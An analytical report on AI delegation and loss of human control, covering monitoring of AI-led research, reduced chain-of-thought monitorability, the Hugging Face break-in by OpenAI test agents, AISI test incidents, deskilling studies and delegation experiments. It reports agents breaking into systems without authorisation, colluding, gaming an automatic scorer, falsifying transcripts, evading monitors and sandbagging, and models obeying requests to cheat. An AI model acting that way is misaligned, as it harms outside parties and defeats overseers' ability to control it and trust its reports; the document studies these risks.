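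The largest reported increase in scale comes from Israel. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where intelligence officers used to produce 50 a year. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* published accounts by anonymous intelligence officers, who said another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The officers and the army disagree about how much checking took place, but in both accounts a human formally approved the strike.

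Military gains also differ from the others in who benefits. A cure helps patients in every country, whereas faster targeting helps one side at the other's expense, and in the air-defence game both sides ended up worse off once both had delegated. Some military gains are shared more widely, for example if better target identification spares civilians, but the figures above measure only output and hits, not lives saved.

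In early 2026, the question of human review led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department but excluded two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either excluded use, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law.

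Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. When Anthropic refused to drop the exclusions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The two sides disagreed about whether a company or the government should decide when people can safely stop approving every strike, though neither claimed that a human must always approve them.

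### The distance to the promised benefits

Amodei gave the fullest description of the hoped-for benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and works many times faster than people. He thought it could help biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. People could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps live to 150. In his most hopeful scenario, poor countries' economies would grow by 20% a year.

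The gap is easiest to measure for growth. Even if the 30% rise in software releases were a real gain in value and every industry achieved it, the economy would need another gain of that size about every 33 months, for decades, to match the 10% yearly growth in Jones's example. Growth of 20% a year would require one about every 17 months. So far, the 30% applies only to developers who have adopted all three kinds of tools, in the industry where AI is most advanced. People are also not using new apps more.

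The forecast could still be right. In the GitHub study, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the gain tripled as developers added agents. A system that could do every stage of the work as well as people would also remove the human bottleneck assumed in the weak-link calculation. Demirer and colleagues measured tools that still depend on people, so their results do not rule out much faster growth under such a system, but they are not evidence that it will happen either.

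In medicine, a discovery can take decades to become a treatment. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA in 1987, others turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. Those 36 years would shrink to less than four at the tenfold speed that Amodei expects. Anthropic's enzyme system is still near the start of this process and may not lead to a treatment. Claude shortened a search from weeks or months to 21 hours, but even a search of several months would be a very small part of 36 years.

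Amodei's tenfold figure already allows for the time that experiments, clinical trials and regulation take. He argues that better-designed drugs would need shorter trials, because large effects are easier to detect. That is plausible for some diseases, and the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines supports it. The argument is weaker for ageing, because showing that a treatment helps people live to 150 could take many decades unless researchers find a reliable early sign that it works.

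Medicine matters most to the case for taking large risks, because longer life justifies them in Bostrom's model and in most versions of Jones's. But the evidence of gains so far is strongest in software and mathematics. The medical evidence is mainly laboratory results, and none of the biological work described here has yet been used to treat a patient.

People obtained these gains without handing control to AI. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty proof, and Anthropic's scientists choose which of Claude's suggestions to test. These gains are a reason to delegate more work to AI in this way, including in medical research. Justifying a handover of control would require evidence that keeping the power to stop or correct AI does more harm than it prevents. The closest thing to such evidence so far is the delay that human reviewers cause in software development.

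## Loss of oversight, skill and agency observed so far

Companies that build AI have begun to shorten that delay by having AI do more of the research and checking, so they are one place to look for early signs that people are losing control. Other places to look are tests in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, hospitals where doctors have got used to AI help, and private conversations in which people ask AI what to do. In each case it matters whether people can get back what they have lost.

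### Research that AI leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human does. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

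Anthropic rated itself, using its own models and internal records such as Slack messages. The categories can also count someone as supervising whether they read every line or only glance at the result, and that difference matters for control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on a related question. After reviewing the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about using the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. The index improves on the survey by relying on work records instead of opinions, but outsiders still need to repeat the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which may let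 them do so.

Anthropic's figures on checking are better evidence about control than the 26% figure. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened each action before it took effect. It blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. People look at roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000, or one case for every 4.5 million decisions.

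The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Human experts could find out which by reading a random sample of the work that no system had flagged.

Anthropic's staff can still take the work back from Claude, so this remains delegation, but that would get harder if they lost the ability to do it themselves. In June the company said that Claude wrote 80% of its code and that human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The models are also improving at research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test in 2024, and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Neither figure shows that Anthropic's researchers have become less skilled, and nobody has published a test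 of whether they have.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Much of this monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Plans to cheat often appear there. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said this method worked less well on the new model than on the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's technical document as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

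OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. The company infers that the danger may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

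These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it does by default. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and reports that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. The test results make this drop harder to interpret, because flags also fall when a monitor misses more misbehaviour. In a hypothetical case, the old model misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80, while the new model misbehaves in 80 and the monitor catches 40. Flags halve, but misbehaviour falls by only a fifth. If OpenAI's flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, some of the reported drop could be due to missed misbehaviour.

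Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra's reasoning than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A company can still go back to a design that is easier to monitor, but it would give up some efficiency, and its rivals might not follow.

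### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

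OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which is 58% of the agents that used the board but at most 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the board while the attack was growing took part.

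Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, and the attack did not improve their results.

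Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorised but carried on. One stopped because of such doubts but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents were too ready to accept goals from one another, which makes it look risky to rely on one agent to restrain another.

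OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, security staff closed some of the gaps and accidentally erased the board. The leaders handling the response did not realise what the board was for, and the tests resumed. The agents rebuilt the board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

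OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, the same day the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Staff began to shut down the tests, traced the Hugging Face attack to their own agents on 20 July, and later quarantined the model behind most of the activity. People did not regain control until eight days after the break-in and about seven weeks after the first warning.

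OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, it monitored much of its other work this way, but not these tests. It has since improved its monitors using lessons from the attack, so they may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the safeguards that surround its public products. In a later version of the test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure.

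The outside investigation was only partly independent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. The agreed scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators found errors in these pages, expect there are more, and cannot rule out that Sol misled them. They think they could not have done the work in the time available without Sol.

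The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries about what they were doing. The investigators found only small and obvious trials, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records to establish what an AI has done.

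### Unauthorised actions in British tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, or 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The table shows that these runs were spread unevenly between models.

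| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share of runs | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

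The 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions left by earlier ones, so the runs were not independent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. But in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence too, because models that misbehaved in 5% of runs would still get through 44 runs without an incident about one time in ten.

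The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Nobody at AISI or OpenAI was watching the agents as they worked, so at both organisations it took days for general security monitoring to catch the problem. Shutting down the runs was much easier, but these agents were trying to pass a test, and an AI trying to stay in operation might be much harder to stop.

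### Doctors' detection rates after routine AI use

People can also lose control if they forget how to do the work they have delegated. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

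| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients before they started using AI, and in 224 of every 1,000 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts may become less attentive when they search without them.

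Other changes may also have lowered the detection rate. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may miss more. AI appears to have made up for some of any loss of skill, but even with its help the detection rate was lower than before AI arrived. How much of the remaining gap comes from workload or a different mix of patients cannot be determined from these figures. Randomised experiments on other tasks can separate such causes better.

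The study also does not show that the loss lasts, because nobody tracked these doctors after taking the AI away. A habit formed over three months might disappear after a few weeks of practice without AI. A hospital could protect doctors' skills by scheduling regular days without AI, though they would miss more adenomas on those days if the AI helps find them.

A more lasting loss could come from doctors who never acquire the skill. Suppose that a tenth of a hospital's doctors leave each year and that every replacement has trained only with AI. After seven years, fewer than half of the doctors would have learned to work without it, and after 20 years, only about one in eight. The hospital could still stop using AI, but it would have to retrain most of its doctors, and few people would be left to teach them.

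Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control. Few sailors can now navigate by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. Losing a skill is more dangerous when people need it to check or replace the AI. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma is less able to tell when the AI has missed one.

### Users who let Claude decide

Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked with Anthropic researchers on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from one week in December 2025. The study defines a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

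A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might ask it to make one personal decision after another. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" after sending a message Claude had drafted. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. The table gives some of the results, with counts calculated from the rates.

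| What the ratings detected | Share of conversations | Roughly one in | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | 0.3% | 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 | 270 |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounts for about 40% of use. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked for a script for every romantic message and sent it almost unchanged.

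The true rate of harm could be higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. Claude's ratings could also be wrong in either direction. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can separate "moderate" from "severe". Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether Claude made its users less independent than they would otherwise have been, since people also take bad advice from friends, horoscopes and websites.

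The evidence on trends comes from a different set of conversations, in which users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with such potential, so a company that trains its models to please people in the short term could encourage dependence without meaning to. But approval does not prove that users were misled, because some people may want to leave certain decisions to someone else.

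Most of this dependence looks reversible. A user who regrets a message has already begun to judge the advice independently, and can stop asking for it. The study covers single conversations, so it cannot show how many users rely on Claude for years or find it hard to stop. It is even further from showing that society is losing control, since millions of people can take poor advice about relationships and still vote out a government. The evidence for a wider loss of control would be stronger if researchers found the same deference among officials and managers, whose decisions affect many people.

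### What the pauses show

After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and it reported significant costs and delays to its research. It also kept many other Astra projects paused until they met stricter security requirements. In September, OpenAI again halted work on its most capable models. The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

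These decisions are good evidence that a leading company could still stop its systems and would sometimes accept a commercial loss to do so. They are weaker evidence that people could stop an AI they had come to depend on. OpenAI paused training and tests and held back a model that the public did not yet have, so it did not have to take a working system away from hospitals or an army. The decisions delayed OpenAI's work and helped its competitors, whereas switching off the AI that distributes medical research money would also deprive patients of treatment.

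OpenAI itself chose when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume, and another company might choose differently. Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead, and called for a way to verify that companies in several countries were slowing down together.

Speed may become another obstacle. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is much faster than eight days, but the company does not consider it enough and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for the most serious cases. An automatic system could stop agents before anyone had read the alert, but people would then depend on it to recognise the danger. They would need to test it regularly and keep a way to shut the agents down themselves.

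## Controlled experiments on delegating decisions

Observing deployed systems seldom shows what caused a change. In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, doctors found fewer adenomas after AI was introduced, but they were also busier. An experimenter can separate the effect of AI from other causes by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in skill, workload and everything else, so any later difference comes from the AI or from chance. Experimenters can also create choices that rarely occur in ordinary life, such as one in which deciding for yourself brings no better result than letting someone else decide.

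### The price people put on deciding

People may want to make a decision themselves because they expect to choose better than someone else would, or because they like being the one who chooses. The philosophical case for self-rule depends on the second reason, which is hard to observe on its own because the two nearly always occur together.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value people place on control itself from the value of the outcomes it brings. In each pair of participants, one person, the principal, could either choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it or pass both decisions to a partner. Effort cost money but made the project more likely to succeed. The principal set the minimum effort the partner had to choose for her to delegate. At that minimum, she should not mind which of them was in charge.

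Whether the principal keeps control or delegates, she has some chance of a high payment and some chance of a low one, so each arrangement is a gamble. Later in the experiment, she valued the same two gambles when she had no decision to make or delegate. Suppose she valued the gamble from keeping control at 100 and the one from delegating at 115. Because she had earlier treated the two arrangements as equally good, being in charge must have been worth 15 to her. Across the experiment, this gap averaged about 17% of the value of the gamble with control, and a large majority of principals put a positive value on deciding.

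The principal's decision also affected her partner's earnings, so part of the 17% could reflect a taste for power over someone else. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), removed this complication with a simpler method. They first had each participant make ten choices between lotteries to find two that the participant liked equally. They then asked how much the participant would pay to pick between those two instead of having another person pick. The participant had no financial reason to pay anything, since both lotteries were equally attractive.

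Among 1,422 people recruited online, the average person would pay 5% of what the lottery was worth. The average hides a sharp division:

| What participants would do | Share | Average price, as a share of the lottery's value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Errors in finding the two equal lotteries could have produced some of this. But the average was slightly higher, at 5.6%, in the half of the sample whose choices were most consistent. Freundt and colleagues calculate that errors in that group could account for less than 1% of the lotteries' value. They got similar results from university students in a laboratory.

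People also seem to care who or what makes the decision in their place. When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average price fell by half. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting. Participants delegated too little even after learning that the agent performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. This suggests that much apparent distrust of AI is a general reluctance to give up decisions.

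One explanation is that people dislike being subject to somebody else's will, which neither a coin nor a simple program has. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested this idea in France and Japan and found little support for it. Their participants also valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive, and neither independence from other people nor a desire for power made a measurable difference. If self-reliance were the whole explanation, a coin should be as unwelcome as a person, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The question matters for superintelligence because a system that makes plans for society is more like a human ruler than a coin.

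These prices can be used in the earlier calculation, which treated lost control as a lower quality of life. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk of extinction under Bostrom's formula is 44% for a launch that would give people 1,400 years of life. That limit would fall to 41% if losing control made every later year 5% worse, and to 33% if it made them 17% worse. On these figures, the pleasure of deciding would affect the case for superintelligence much less than the choice of discount rate does.

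That calculation probably understates the loss. People make hundreds of choices a day, so they hardly notice giving up one between two lotteries. Someone who sells a glass of water for a few pence would not sell all the water they will ever drink at the same price per glass. The experiments also exclude, by design, the value of control as protection against bad decisions. They measure only the value that remains when the other decision-maker is certain to choose equally well, and nobody can be certain of that with a superintelligence.

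The average participant in *Choosing (not) to choose* placed such a low value on keeping control that they would gain by delegating any single choice to an AI whose choices were 10% better. This suggests how control could erode through delegations that each look sensible.

### How small a say people accept

People who refuse to hand over a decision completely are often satisfied with a very small right to intervene. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how well 20 real high-school students had done in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

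Before deciding, some participants learned that they would have to accept the model's predictions unchanged, and others that they could make limited changes. The researchers randomly assigned these conditions, first to 288 people in a university laboratory and then to 816 people online.

| What participants could change | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
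| Any 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | Not tested |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

Participants who could adjust the model's predictions predicted more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model. Cutting the maximum adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to their willingness to use it. Those allowed 2 percentiles adjusted the predictions by 1.3 percentiles on average.

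Being able to move a prediction by 2 percentiles is almost useless for correcting a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. Participants may have understood this and just wanted to fix small things that looked odd, which did them little harm. But the result is uncomfortable for anyone who expects people's desire for control to protect them. Officials who would refuse to let an AI distribute medical research money might agree if they could adjust each grant by 2%, which would make them feel involved without letting them reverse a bad decision.

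A third experiment suggests that this feeling can grow with use. Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten predictions by an assigned method, told them how well they had done, and then let them choose a method for ten more. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe that it predicted better than they did, and more likely to choose it for the next ten. This was good judgement in this task, because the model did predict better. If nobody could check a system's quality, a token right to adjust it might raise people's confidence in the same way, whether or not the system deserved it.

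### Cheating through an AI

People who delegate a task may also want it done differently from how they would do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a standard measure of cheating. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for each point they reported, up to 60 cents, so they could earn more by lying.

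In the first experiment, with 597 Americans, the researchers randomly assigned some people to report the rolls themselves. Others had to instruct a simple computer program to report for them in one of three ways: writing an exact rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for the program to learn from, or turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

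| How participants reported | Roughly how many were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the program | 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved almost identically. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without spelling it out. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" knows they are lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

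The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so a person who picked one at random would look honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. The pattern also held when the researchers measured how much people cheated instead of whether they did, but random settings would inflate that measure too. The gap between reporting in person and writing rules was still 20 percentage points, and it avoids this problem because people who wrote six rules could not appear dishonest by setting a dial carelessly.

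The same team then compared AI agents with human ones. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language and recruited 975 others to carry them out. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, whether the agent was a person or an AI. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. People obeyed at most about 40%, even though they were offered a financial reward for obeying.

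In a further experiment, participants' earnings were subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The AI models obeyed about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, again more often than people did. This time, participants also gave slightly more dishonest instructions to AI, intending an AI agent to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

This experiment provides some of the most direct evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that rulers are restrained partly because officials and police can refuse orders. Cheating over a few cents is much less serious than firing on protesters, but in both cases a person with something to lose receives an improper instruction. Most people in the experiment refused, while most AI models did not. A government that replaced its officials with models like these would lose this restraint on its rulers, even if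 the models were aligned in the narrow sense of doing what their users wanted.

Developers can train or instruct an AI to refuse. In the die-rolling task, a general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models. The only message that made all four mostly refuse was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. To rely on such bans, a company would need to foresee each kind of wrongdoing. All four models are old, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part even though no one had forbidden it. Newer models might therefore do better, but someone would need to repeat the test to find out.

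Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where group members are likely to lose their remaining money unless they jointly contribute enough to avert a disaster. This is possibly because they had to settle on a plan in advance and could not hold back later if others gave too little. The same paper also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose human agents to share money on their behalf and tended to pick the ones who gave least away. People therefore used agents to avoid feeling selfish before they could delegate to AI, but AI makes this easier and may lack the scruples a human agent would have.

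After trying both delegating and reporting for themselves, 74% of the participants who had written instructions said they would rather report for themselves in future. A default of not delegating could therefore prevent some of the harm. But these tasks were small and rather dull, and fewer people might turn down help with work that took all day.

### Practising with AI and working without it

Experiments on learning can show more clearly than hospital records whether AI weakens people's skills. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that teachers designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their notes and textbooks. All the pupils then took an exam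 without help.

| How pupils practised | Practice score, compared with notes and books | Exam score, compared with notes and books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. This matters for control because people who overestimate their own skill will see no need to keep practising. The second chatbot improved practice scores without reducing learning, so pupils did not have to give up AI to protect their skill. However, they did not end up better at mathematics.

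Adults learning a professional skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, that half averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

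The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Some people in the AI group scored well, mostly those who had asked the assistant to explain things instead of letting it write everything. But they chose how to use it, so they may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. The first round measured participants' initial ability, which makes the comparison fairer, but it could not identify those who were about to lose interest and would have learned little anyway.

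According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's immediate work while their later unaided ability stays the same or falls, depending on how the tool works. The paper warns that this does not prove AI is eroding learning across society. Experiments that measure learning are small and short, and records of AI use, which cover millions of people, do not show what those people learned.

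The programmers took their quiz right after the task, so the study shows only that they learned less that day. A week of ordinary practice might close the gap. Lasting harm would require people to keep learning with AI for years. The experiments make such harm more plausible than the colonoscopy study could, because they show that AI itself can reduce learning in the short term.

### Language models in simulated wars

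Armed forces now use AI mostly to find and rank targets, and it would be unethical to put an AI in command of a real army as an experiment. Researchers instead put language models in charge of fictional countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight such countries over a simulated two weeks. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched simulated nuclear weapons.

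Those results are weak evidence about current systems, since the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and earlier. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a newer set of simulated nuclear crises, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival powers. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to retaliation more often than to compliance.

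The 95% figure comes from only 21 games, all about similar crises, so it is not an estimate of what these models would do in a real one. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, in which nuclear standoffs tend to end dramatically. Newer systems have replaced all three models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is a broader test that covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation, so it gives models more opportunities to show restraint.

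A high rate of escalation by AI models means more if people in the same position would escalate less. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach but differed over particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. These too were older models. The newer games had no human group, so there is no way to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scenarios.

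Even uncertain results of this kind could affect whether governments delegate. If wargames persuaded both states in the air-defence game that the loss from unstoppable crises was greater than 5, rather than 3, neither would want to delegate first. But leaders would have to trust the simulations, and those who already rely on AI to keep up with a rival have a reason to distrust them.

### From a laboratory choice to a permanent one

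Participants who delegated a die roll or a prediction in these experiments gave up control for less than an hour, and most had no more than a few dollars at stake. A permanent handover is different in kind because it also removes the chance to learn from the result and change course.

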